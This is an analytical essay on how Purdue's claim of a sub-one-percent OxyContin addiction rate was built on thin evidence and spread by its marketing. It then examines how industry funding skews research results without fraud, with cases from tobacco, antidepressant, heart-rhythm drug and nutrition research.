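Purdue cited three publications, all older than OxyContin. The best known is a letter by Hershel Jick, a drug specialist at Boston University Medical Center, and his assistant Jane Porter, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. They had searched the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one dose of a narcotic, an older word for an opioid. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction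 was rare in such patients. The headline of the five-sentence letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", did not mention hospitals.

For the second publication, Perry and Heidrich sent questionnaires to 151 American burn units asking how they managed patients' pain during wound cleaning. They collected no patient data and set no criteria for addiction, so they relied on what staff had noticed and remembered.

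The third, by Medina and Diamond, examined drug dependency at a headache clinic, and its results hardly support Purdue's claim. Of more than 2,000 patients, only 62 had taken narcotics, or painkillers combined with barbiturates, at least four times a week for six months. Thirteen of the 62 were dependent on the drugs or abusing them. Egilman and colleagues give this as 19 percent, though 13 out of 62 is 21 percent. The rate falls to about half a percent if the 13 are divided by everyone in the clinic's records. Some of the 13 may have had trouble with barbiturates rather than opioids. Diamond told the *New York Times* in 2003 that Purdue's description of the risk "distorts the picture".

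Doctors who favoured wider use of opioids also drew on a 1986 paper by the pain specialists Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, which described 38 patients who had taken opioids for a long time. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of opioids and the brain, notes that Portenoy and Foley reported misuse in only two. These patients resembled future OxyContin users much more closely than Porter and Jick's did. But two out of 38 is already 5 percent, and with so few patients the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1 percent to about 18 percent.

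### What four cases in 11,882 can show

The rate in Porter and Jick's letter is

4 ÷ 11,882 ≈ 0.00034,

which is 0.034 percent, or about one patient in 3,000. A doctor who looked it up might have thought Purdue was being cautious, since "less than 1 percent" leaves room for a rate thirty times as high. The sample was also large enough. Allowing for chance, the rate of documented addiction in patients like these was probably between 0.01 and 0.09 percent.

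Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital, where staff controlled every dose, and some received a single pill or injection, whereas OxyContin patients took the drug at home, often for months, and could raise the dose themselves. Addiction develops with repeated use, and Porter and Jick did not follow anyone after discharge. They also counted a case only if a doctor or nurse had written it in the file. Only about 450 of the patients had taken oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, and none had taken it in a slow-release form. Jick later testified that the letter contained no information about people taking OxyContin.

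Some invented numbers show how a serious risk could leave so few traces in hospital files. Suppose that one in ten of these patients went on taking opioids for months, and that one in ten of that group became addicted. Suppose also that one in ten of the addicted patients showed signs before leaving hospital, and that the staff recorded a third of those cases. The files would then contain about

11,882 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 ≈ 4 cases.

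Porter and Jick would have found the same four cases if only one long-term patient in a hundred became addicted but all who did showed signs before discharge. Their data therefore cannot show whether the risk in long-term treatment is 1 percent or 10 percent.

The letter itself was a short, accurate report on hospital patients, and its conclusion was about those patients.

### How other authors used the letter

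Leung, Juurlink and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that cited the 1980 letter. Eleven other letters published in the journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half, must therefore have done both. One author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

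Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. In the same year, two medical societies for pain specialists published a joint statement in favour of opioids for chronic pain, and one of them began a campaign to have doctors check pain as a "fifth vital sign", alongside pulse and temperature. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much of the increase was due to Purdue and how much to the wider movement to treat pain.

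People with no motive to misquote the letter also do so, even when they are warning readers about it. CBS News opened its story on the 2017 findings with nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs", but that is the number whose files Porter and Jick searched, not the number who received opioids. *The opioid epidemic* places the four addictions after the patients had left hospital, a period the letter does not cover.

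In 2017 the journal attached a note to the letter, warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" it. Jick told NPR Illinois that no drug company had ever consulted him about using it, and that he would not have published it if he had known what would follow. Heavy citation does not show that the letter changed prescribing, however, and Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter by itself had a profound effect on care. Its influence depended on people repeating its claim to doctors who would never read the original.

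### How the reassurance reached doctors

Purdue knew before it launched OxyContin that fear of addiction would limit sales. In early 1995 it obtained market research on forty doctors, some of whom regarded the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. Purdue acknowledged this research in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* it signed in May 2007, when it pleaded guilty in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia to misbranding OxyContin. Misbranding means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling, which legally includes brochures and other sales material.

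Purdue could answer doctors' worry about addiction in person through its sales representatives. It expanded its sales force from 318 to 671 representatives and the list of doctors they called on from about 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*, which takes the figures from the physician Art Van Zee. The representatives were paid about $55,000 a year and could earn bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000.

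Purdue told its representatives that they could describe OxyContin as potentially less likely to cause addiction than immediate-release opioids, which patients take every few hours. This claim compares OxyContin with other drugs, while the one-percent claim is about how many patients become addicted. A drug could be less addictive than its rivals and still addict a tenth of the people who take it. A busy doctor would probably have understood both claims to mean that there was no need to worry about addiction.

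The comparison rested on a plausible idea about blood levels. An immediate-release pill quickly raises the amount of drug in the blood and then wears off, so the patient may feel a rush followed by returning pain, and could come to crave the rush. A tablet that releases the drug over twelve hours might avoid this. In October 1995 Purdue sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a proposed graph of OxyContin's blood levels, with the statement that OxyContin gave "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" than immediate-release oxycodone. The graph did not show immediate-release oxycodone, and it used a logarithmic scale, which tends to flatten swings. The agency suggested plotting both drugs so that readers could judge for themselves, but Purdue deleted the statement instead.

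In a December 1998 training session, a pharmacist hired by Purdue repeated the claim to all the company's district sales managers, telling them that OxyContin had significantly fewer peaks and troughs in blood levels and so caused less euphoria and less abuse. The pharmacist used a drawing instead of the graph from Purdue's clinical data. From about 1999, some trainees drew their own blood-level graphs, and sales representatives then used similar drawings with doctors.

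The tablet releases oxycodone slowly only if it is swallowed whole, because crushing it frees much of a twelve-hour dose at once. Purdue's representatives told some doctors that it was hard to extract the drug for injection. The company's own study had found that a drug abuser could get about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a 10-milligram tablet by crushing it, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton.

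Much of the promotion looked like medical education or patient support. Purdue paid doctors to speak about opioids to other doctors, which was probably more persuasive than a visit from a salesman. *Pills and the damage done* describes free seminars at which pain specialists and patient charities encouraged doctors to get over their "opiophobia", an irrational fear of opioids. Purdue also paid for a pain course that the American Medical Association offered in 2007. Purdue owned and published Partners Against Pain, a website for patients that was presented as an alliance of patients, carers and health workers. A video called "From one pain patient to another" told viewers not to be afraid of what they had heard about opioids and to find the right doctor. A doctor who had ignored the salesman might then hear the same message from colleagues, a professional association and patients.

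### The label

Doctors could reasonably have trusted OxyContin's label more than its salesmen, because the FDA had approved the label. The original label included the statement that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The sentence gives no evidence and does not identify who believed this. Purdue later admitted that it had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers.

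Some sales representatives exaggerated this cautious sentence, telling doctors it meant that OxyContin gave no "buzz" and that they could even use the drug to "weed out" addicts, who would presumably want something else. By March 2000 Purdue staff were receiving reports of abuse from several communities. That November the company limited the sentence to the drug "when used properly for the management of pain".

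That condition made the claim almost impossible to disprove, since anyone who became addicted could be said to have used the drug improperly. Purdue's other reassurances had similar conditions. The original label described addiction as very rare when opioids were "legitimately used". Dalhousie University's *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada* quotes a September 2000 advertisement in a Canadian medical journal that told doctors abuse was not a problem in pain patients for whom the opioid was "appropriately indicated".

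In July 2001 the FDA had Purdue revise the label, and the revision removed the sentence about slow absorption. The agency had concluded that Purdue's three publications did not support a claim of low risk. The new label replaced "very rare" with a statement that data were "not available to establish the true incidence of addiction" in patients with chronic pain. Such data had not been available in 1995 either. Yet the sentence just before this statement on the new label still described addiction in properly managed patients as "reported to be rare".

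### Pseudoaddiction

Doctors who prescribed the drug would eventually see patients who demanded higher doses, asked for it by name or ran out early. This behaviour should have made them doubt the one-percent figure, but a concept from 1989, pseudoaddiction, offered another explanation. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, traced it to a report by David Weissman and David Haddox on a single patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia, pneumonia and chest pain who had begun asking for morphine early and moaning or crying to get it. Weissman and Haddox judged that he was in pain because his doses were too small and too far apart, and that he was not addicted. They recommended trusting the patient and giving adequate opioids.

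The report that introduced "pseudoaddiction", the idea that patients can seem addicted because their pain is undertreated, may well have been right about its one patient. A dying patient who begs for morphine is not showing moral weakness. But the concept spread to patients with bad backs. Greene and Chambers found 224 articles that mentioned pseudoaddiction by 2014, and none tested whether it existed as a condition separate from addiction. Only 18 contained any new argument. Twelve of these supported the idea, including all four that disclosed drug-company funding, and six questioned it. That looks suspicious, though if funding were unrelated to an article's position, all four funded articles would still have been among the supporters about one time in six. The original report disclosed no company support.

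The proposed way to tell pseudoaddiction from addiction was to give more opioids and see whether the troublesome behaviour stopped. But people with an addiction also stop seeking a drug for a while when someone gives it to them, so the test can't distinguish the two. In 2003 Elander and colleagues suggested instead that doctors apply the standard psychiatric criteria for addiction, but count behaviour that met them as pseudoaddiction if it was connected with pain. Nearly everyone in a pain clinic is in pain, so a doctor who followed this rule strictly would diagnose almost no addiction and could honestly report a rate below one percent.

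In a 2019 lawsuit, Massachusetts accused Purdue of telling doctors and patients that signs of addiction were really pseudoaddiction and that the remedy was a higher dose. By 2011, even some of the concept's supporters thought doctors were applying it too widely.

### The withdrawal data

One of Purdue's own studies also looked worse in the company's files than in the published article. In this trial of OxyContin for osteoarthritis, patients on low doses stopped taking the drug for scheduled breaks. The article, which Purdue staff had helped to draft, appeared in March 2000. It described two patients with withdrawal symptoms after higher doses, but reported no "withdrawal syndrome" during the breaks and concluded that patients on less than 60 milligrams a day could stop without tapering.

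A year before publication, a British affiliate had sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the trial whose symptoms might have been withdrawal. Its analysts noted that restlessness and anxiety can also come from returning pain, but thought it safer to report too many cases than too few. In February 2001 another review listed eleven patients, about a tenth of the 106 who had started. An employee asked whether this was worth writing up or would "add to the current negative press". A supervisor answered, "I would not write it up at this point." Over the next few months Purdue sent its representatives 10,615 more copies of the original article.

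Withdrawal is not the same as addiction, so these data do not give an addiction rate. They do show the company deciding whether to correct the evidence or use it to sell its drug.

The journal, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, has not retracted the article. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper* reported in August 2026 that the editors had again refused a request to do so, because they saw no fabricated or falsified data. One surviving author had signed the request but then changed his mind, saying that the manuscript was accurate. He had earlier told the doctor who organised the request that Purdue had not given him all the relevant information. Even if the editors are right about the data, the article advises doctors that patients can stop the drug abruptly, and Purdue, which paid for the study, had reason to doubt this before the article appeared.

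### How often do patients become addicted?

No single figure is correct for all patients, and published estimates vary widely. The lowest well-known one comes from a 2010 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies. Noble and colleagues found signs of addiction in 0.27 percent of long-term patients in the studies that reported on it. In 2011, Boscarino and colleagues found that 34.9 percent of long-term patients had met the criteria for an opioid use disorder at some point in their lives. *Rates of opioid misuse, abuse, and addiction in chronic pain* (Vowles and colleagues, 2015) put addiction at 8 to 12 percent. Thomas and colleagues (2024) pooled a larger set of studies and found a rate of 9.3 percent for dependence or opioid use disorder, which is within Vowles's range.

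| Patients | What counted as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick: hospital patients given at least one dose | Addiction noted in the hospital file | 0.03% |
| Noble and colleagues: long-term patients, mostly in treatment studies | Signs of addiction that the investigators happened to report | 0.27% |
| Portenoy and Foley: 38 long-term patients | Misuse that the doctors noticed | 5% |
| Vowles and colleagues: patients with chronic pain | Continued use despite harm | 8–12% |
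| Medina and Diamond: 62 regular users at a headache clinic | Dependence or abuse | 21% |
| Boscarino and colleagues: long-term patients | Opioid use disorder at any time in life | 34.9% |

Much of the spread in reported addiction rates comes from how hard the researchers looked. Investigators who run a treatment study usually want to know whether a drug relieves pain, and may record addiction only if it is obvious. They often exclude people with a history of drug problems, who are at higher risk. Addiction may also go unrecorded among patients who drop out, and in Purdue's osteoarthritis trial only 38 of the 106 who started remained after a year. Surveys of patients in ordinary care avoid some of these problems, but the rate can be higher at a clinic that attracts difficult cases.

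The definition of addiction also affects the measured rate, though less than one might expect. Older psychiatric criteria counted tolerance (needing more of a drug for the same effect) and withdrawal as signs of addiction, even in patients who took their pills exactly as prescribed. Critics reasonably suspected that this inflated the rates. The newer criteria exclude both signs for patients under proper medical supervision, but when Boscarino and colleagues applied both versions to the same people, the rate fell only from 35.5 to 34.9 percent. Their figure is high mainly for other reasons, including that it counts addiction at any point in a person's life.

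A doctor planning months of treatment should probably give most weight to estimates around 10 percent. At that rate, about 100 of 1,000 such patients would become addicted, compared with fewer than ten under Purdue's figure. The risk is much lower for someone who takes opioids for three days after an operation, and "rare" may be a fair description of it.

### Who was responsible?

Purdue did not invent the belief that pain patients seldom become addicted. Attitudes had begun to change in the 1980s. Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* quotes Ted Cicero, a researcher on opioid use, on "a big push" by medical groups in the early 1990s against the undertreatment of pain. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* recounts that many states then passed laws protecting doctors who prescribed opioids at high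 doses or for long periods. Most of these doctors were trying to help people whom medicine had neglected, and if they were wrong about addiction, it was mostly an honest mistake.

Regulators share the blame. The FDA approved a label that called addiction very rare, without data to support it. Yet its own reviewer found OxyContin about as good as immediate-release oxycodone, wrote "I would not allow a 'better' claim", and advised limits on competitive promotion. Curtis Wright, who reviewed the drug for the agency, later took a job at Purdue and testified in 2003 that he still thought addiction to OxyContin was rare. When federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue in April 2026, she also harshly criticized the government for approving the drug and missing signs of abuse (Mulvihill, 2026).

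Purdue's guilty pleas are strong evidence that the company did not simply share a common mistake. In 2007 it agreed that some of its supervisors and employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers "with the intent to defraud or mislead". By the middle of 2001, the company had taken in about $2.8 billion from the drug. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that did not require prosecutors to show the executives knew of the fraud. The three did not agree that they had personally known all of the facts.

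Purdue did not admit in 2007 that the one-percent figure was false, and the figure does not appear in the Agreed Statement. Its second guilty plea, in 2020, did not concern addiction rates either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Purdue admitted that from May 2007, the month of its first plea, it misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep opioids off the illegal market. It admitted that it had continued to market opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market. It also admitted paying two doctors through its speaker programme to prescribe more, and paying a medical-records company to steer doctors towards its drugs.

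So the pleas prove that Purdue deliberately deceived people about how OxyContin compared with other drugs, but not whether anyone at the company disbelieved the one-percent figure. An exchange from May 1997 shows that Purdue's staff knew many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and decided to do nothing that might correct them. A company can similarly leave a comforting statistic unchecked without lying about it. The doctors were already mistaken, but Purdue had the sales force to spread their mistake and a reason not to measure the real addiction rate. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* notes that economists have since tied the marketing of OxyContin to the growth in overdose deaths.

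Purdue ceased operations on 1 May 2026, days after its chairman apologised in court "for everything they did". Its successor, Knoa Pharma, sells OxyContin under a settlement that forbids it to market opioids. The California Attorney General says the settlement will also make more than 30 million documents public. These may show whether anyone at Purdue ever checked what Porter and Jick had counted.

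## How funding shifts results without fraud

The journal editors who refused to retract Purdue's osteoarthritis trial said they saw no fabricated or falsified data in it. Most company-funded studies would pass the same check. As a group, though, sponsored studies tend to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor, a tendency researchers call the funding effect. It differs from fraud, in which somebody invents or alters data, and from poor quality, since a careless study can err in either direction. Every study in a group can be honest and competent while the group as a whole favours its sponsors, so researchers have to compare results across many studies to detect the effect.

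### Counting conclusions

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published one of the best-known counts, covering 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke from 1980 to 1995. A review article sums up existing studies, so the authors all drew on much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

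A BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, put the difference at "88 times more likely". That number is an odds ratio, adjusted for article quality and other factors. Because the outcome was common, it exaggerates the ratio of risks, which is about seven (94 percent versus 13 percent). A sevenfold difference is still remarkable among people reading the same literature.

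The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 percent of independent trials found that a drug worked, about 76 percent of sponsored trials would be expected to find the same.

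The review had too little evidence to tell whether company studies show fewer side effects. It had only four papers on the question, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for open trial results, still announced that company studies show fewer harms.

A recent count found a much larger gap in nutrition research. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 papers on meat and health before looking at who had paid for them. Of the 78 papers with declared industry ties, 54 (69%) favoured meat, compared with 28 of the 323 papers without ties (9%). After adjusting for study design and quality, they report an odds ratio of 16. But the papers addressed different questions. A trial of whether beef supplies enough iron is more likely to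 favour meat than a study of bowel cancer, and a meat board is more likely to pay for it. Part of the gap may therefore come from industry influence on which topics are studied, rather than on the answers to a given question.

### The same two drugs, paid for by different people

Companies can fairly reply to all of these counts that a firm usually spends money on products it has reason to believe in, so sponsored trials should do better on average even if everyone involved is scrupulous.

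The economist Tamar Oostrom tested this by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) extended the comparison to 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It counted a drug as sponsored if its maker had paid for the trial or had ties to an author. A drug looked 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when it was sponsored than when it was tested against the same treatment without its maker's involvement.

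The trials of paroxetine against a placebo make the calculation easy to follow:

| | Improved on paroxetine | Improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs, as they claimed, but that they also choose weaker comparison treatments. Both choices inflate a simple count like Cochrane's, but neither can explain a difference that remains when the drug and the comparison treatment stay the same. The effect was larger, 83 percent, when she compared industry-funded trials only with one another. This is hard to explain if companies simply fund the better drugs, because two rival drugs can't each be better than the other.

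Her result comes mostly from antidepressants. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show an effect by themselves. In both fields, someone rates the patient's state of mind, which leaves more room for judgement than counting deaths.

### Where the difference comes from

A sponsor can influence a trial before any data are collected by choosing a question likely to have an answer it wants. Merck, for instance, ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug. That was worth knowing, but Vioxx's effect on the heart mattered more. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

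The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. In 1996 an independent review found that the herb St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then sponsored a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not claim it helped such people. Both findings could easily be true if the herb helps only people with less severe depression.

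A company can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether the drug works better than the usual treatment. It can give the rival drug at too low a dose, so that it seems weak, or at too high a dose, so that it causes more side effects. It can measure an outcome that improves within weeks and end the trial before slower harms appear. Each of these choices often has a legitimate reason. American regulators, for example, recommend testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment.

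After the trial, the company can leave a disappointing result unpublished or publish it with a favorable conclusion. In a Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. This matters because many doctors and journalists read little besides the conclusions.

Oostrom estimated how much each route contributes. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were much alike in dose, length and severity of illness, and the design features she could measure explained only about 4 percent of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from below zero to 45 percent, and she could not observe everything about how a trial was run. Non-publication seems to matter much more. Results for sponsored drugs were more likely to be published when the drug did well, while for unsponsored drugs the link was weak. She estimates that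 publishing every trial would remove between half and nine-tenths of the effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the unseen trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones she had.

### Heart-rhythm drugs and industrial selection

A sponsor can also choose its scientists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes the case of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which many doctors prescribed in the 1980s because they believed a steadier rhythm would prevent heart attacks.

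Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could sometimes make the rhythm worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients lived. Other cardiologists, notably Joel Morganroth, were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether irregular beats became less frequent. The frequency of irregular beats is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial that counted irregular beats took days or weeks, whereas one that measured survival took years and cost far more.

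The manufacturers preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth. They paid for his kind of study and arranged for him to chair a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, where one speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths. Industry-funded researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method gradually became standard, even among scientists with no industry funding. When Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

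In 1989 a large trial called CAST finally measured deaths, and it showed that the drugs it tested greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that this class of drug had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's views in 1986 were the ones he had published in 1978, before he worked with the companies. Holman and Bruner describe his case as industrial selection, in which companies fund scientists whose methods already tend to favour the sponsor, without asking them to change anything. Cigarette makers may have benefited from the same process when they hired the geneticist Clarence Little.

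Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose that 5 of 20 researchers use a method that flatters a drug, and that each of the 20 can treat 75 patients a year. The flattering method then supplies 25 percent of the data. If a company pays for 100 more patients for each of the five, their share becomes

(5 × 175) ÷ (5 × 175 + 15 × 75) ≈ 44 percent.

A newcomer who learns from the most productive researchers now has a 44 percent chance of learning the method that favors the company, even though nobody has changed their mind or done anything wrong. The company can also fund the newcomer.

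Holman and Bruner simulated a community of twenty scientists on a computer. Each scientist chooses between giving a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Each scientist's method shifts these rates slightly up or down. The scientists pool their results, revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and use whichever option looks better. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the replacement copies a colleague's method, with productive colleagues more likely to be copied. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Funding has no effect on how the simulated scientists reason. Even so, modest amounts of company money made the community noticeably less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. Company money had no such effect when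 all the scientists started with the same method.

Public funding did not necessarily help. In one version, a government agency supported every scientist who ran at least 75 trials a round. A scientist who would have managed 60 could reach 80 with the company's help, and so qualify for public money as well. Rewarding merit in this way made the bias worse. The agency improved matters only when it ignored company-funded work in judging who deserved a grant, which real scientists would probably resent. (Many of the industry-funded researchers in the heart-rhythm case did have government grants.)

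A simulation like this can show that funding can skew a field's results even when its scientists are honest, but it can't show how often industrial selection happens. The simulated scientists also never check their methods against an outcome they all accept. CAST corrected cardiology with such a check, by counting deaths, and several industry-funded researchers helped to lead that trial.

### Two more objections

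A 2024 defence of working with industry, *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, argues that none of the dubious practices is exclusive to industry. It says that, short of fraud, any corrupting influence "should be apparent from the protocol, design and analyses", so readers should judge the study and ignore the funder. The Cochrane figures partly support this. Company trials were no worse than others on most standard checks, such as proper randomisation, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

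But the standard checks test whether a trial answered its own question properly. A well-run 1985 trial that measured irregular heartbeats could have passed them all, because the drugs did suppress those beats. The checks also don't reveal whether the company has left three other trials unpublished. The objection is a fair defence of individual papers, and it would be wrong to call a researcher biased merely because a company paid for the work, but it doesn't defend a literature that companies have largely funded.

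Academics also have interests, since they want to make discoveries, win promotion and be proved right. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) points out that any dominant funder, public or private, affects which questions scientists pursue, and publicly funded trials also tend to report favorable results. But academics' ambitions usually don't all favor the same result. A professor who wants an exciting finding can get one by showing that a drug works or that it fails, while the manufacturer always wants to show that it works.

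### Five questions about independence

"Independent" research can mean almost anything. The tobacco council used the word because outside scientists scored its grant applications, although the cigarette companies set its budget. It is more useful to ask five separate questions:

1. Who sets the question?
2. Who chooses the researcher?
3. Who holds the data?
4. Who pays?
5. Who decides on publication?

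A company that holds the data can do a great deal of harm even if somebody else pays for the research. Funding alone gives it little power to do harm if it controls nothing else, although people usually ask only who pays.

Company control of the data is very common. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. In 123 of them, only industry analysts had analysed the results, and the data were openly available to others in just 5. Of the 303 trials that industry had funded alone, 92 percent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. (Highly cited trials are more likely to be successes in the first place.)

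Sources differ on how freely industry-funded researchers can publish. A position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, states that most university contracts with industry allow researchers to publish whatever they find. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, write that agreements constraining academic authors are common in medicine. Both may be right, since a contract can permit publication and still let the sponsor comment on the manuscript or delay it.

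### Trial registration

Researchers register a trial by stating publicly, before it begins, what they will do and which result will count as the main one. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 law, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 published later had. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57 percent of the earlier trials to 8 percent of the later ones.

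Older trials also relied more on surrogates such as blood pressure, which are easier to improve than survival. Sorting the trials by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list shows how much this matters:

| Main outcome | Benefit, before 2000 | Benefit, 2000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| A surrogate, such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
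| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The success rate fell just as steeply among the trials that measured illness or death, so a change in what the trials measured does not explain the fall. Registration might explain it. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the investigators had been free to call that their main result, nearly half of the trials could have looked like successes, not far from the old rate.

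Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. All the early trials were unregistered and all the later ones registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. For example, routine care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. Very large trials also often find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counts 120 of them, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

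At least 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, often free drugs, but nearly all of them found no benefit. Industry support did not generally lead to favorable results under these conditions: a public institute usually helped design and run the trials, and the investigators had committed in advance to the outcome they would measure.

Oostrom provides better evidence on the funding effect itself. The advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though journals and regulators were also becoming stricter in other ways at the time. Registration lets outsiders notice when a trial is missing from the literature, but it doesn't make anyone publish the results. Since 2007, American law has required many trials to report their results. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 the government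 had never fined anyone for failing to do so.

The company funding the research still sets the question, picks the researcher and keeps the data. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between e-cigarette use*, a 2024 review of whether e-cigarettes lead people to smoke, answers worries about its funding by pointing to a registered protocol and a full list of excluded studies. These are good evidence that the reviewers followed their plan, but a plan can favour one side from the start.

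### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980, car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency set up the Health Effects Institute, a joint body to study the health effects of air pollution. Its funding is typically balanced between the agency and the motor industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors* page. Independent experts select, oversee and review the research. Government, industry and others help to guide the priorities, according to the institute's *About HEI* page.

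The funders therefore have some say over the question, but they do not choose the researchers. One funder sells cars and the other regulates them, so each has reason to complain if the work leans towards the other. The 1926 committee on leaded gasoline wanted a similar arrangement but expected the public to pay for everything.

These are the institute's own descriptions, so its record is a better test. In the 1990s industry groups demanded the raw data behind two studies that linked fine soot to early death. Needleman had refused a similar demand over lead. The soot researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so the institute picked a separate team, led by Daniel Krewski, to check the studies using the raw data, without giving the data to the studies' critics. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings.

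The arrangement depends on two funders who want different things and a government willing to keep paying. It would not have worked for lead in 1930, when the government had no interest in paying. It is also slow, and a body that has to satisfy both funders may well avoid the questions either one most dislikes.

### Disclosure and refusal

Disclosure is much cheaper. Journals ask authors to state who paid, and readers can make allowances. But it works only if authors comply. Teimouri and colleagues found that 30 of the 63 meat studies with declared industry funding did not declare a conflict of interest, and only three reported an active role for the sponsor in the design or analysis. Papers with unclear industry ties also favoured meat more often than papers with no ties, which suggests that some authors had not disclosed theirs.

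Even a perfect disclosure shows only who paid for a study, and readers have no good way to know how much to discount its results. They may discount too little and accept biased results, or discount too much, rejecting sound work and insulting the people who did it. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* reports reviewers' comments about authors' employers that would be unacceptable in ordinary academic debate.

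Some journals go further and refuse tobacco-funded research. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from tobacco-related disease. The American Cancer Society, whose data the study used, objected that nearly everyone breathed other people's smoke in 1959, when data collection began, so the "unexposed" group had been exposed too. The controls in Kehoe's lead studies had the same flaw. In 2013 the journal and three of its sister journals stopped considering tobacco-funded papers.

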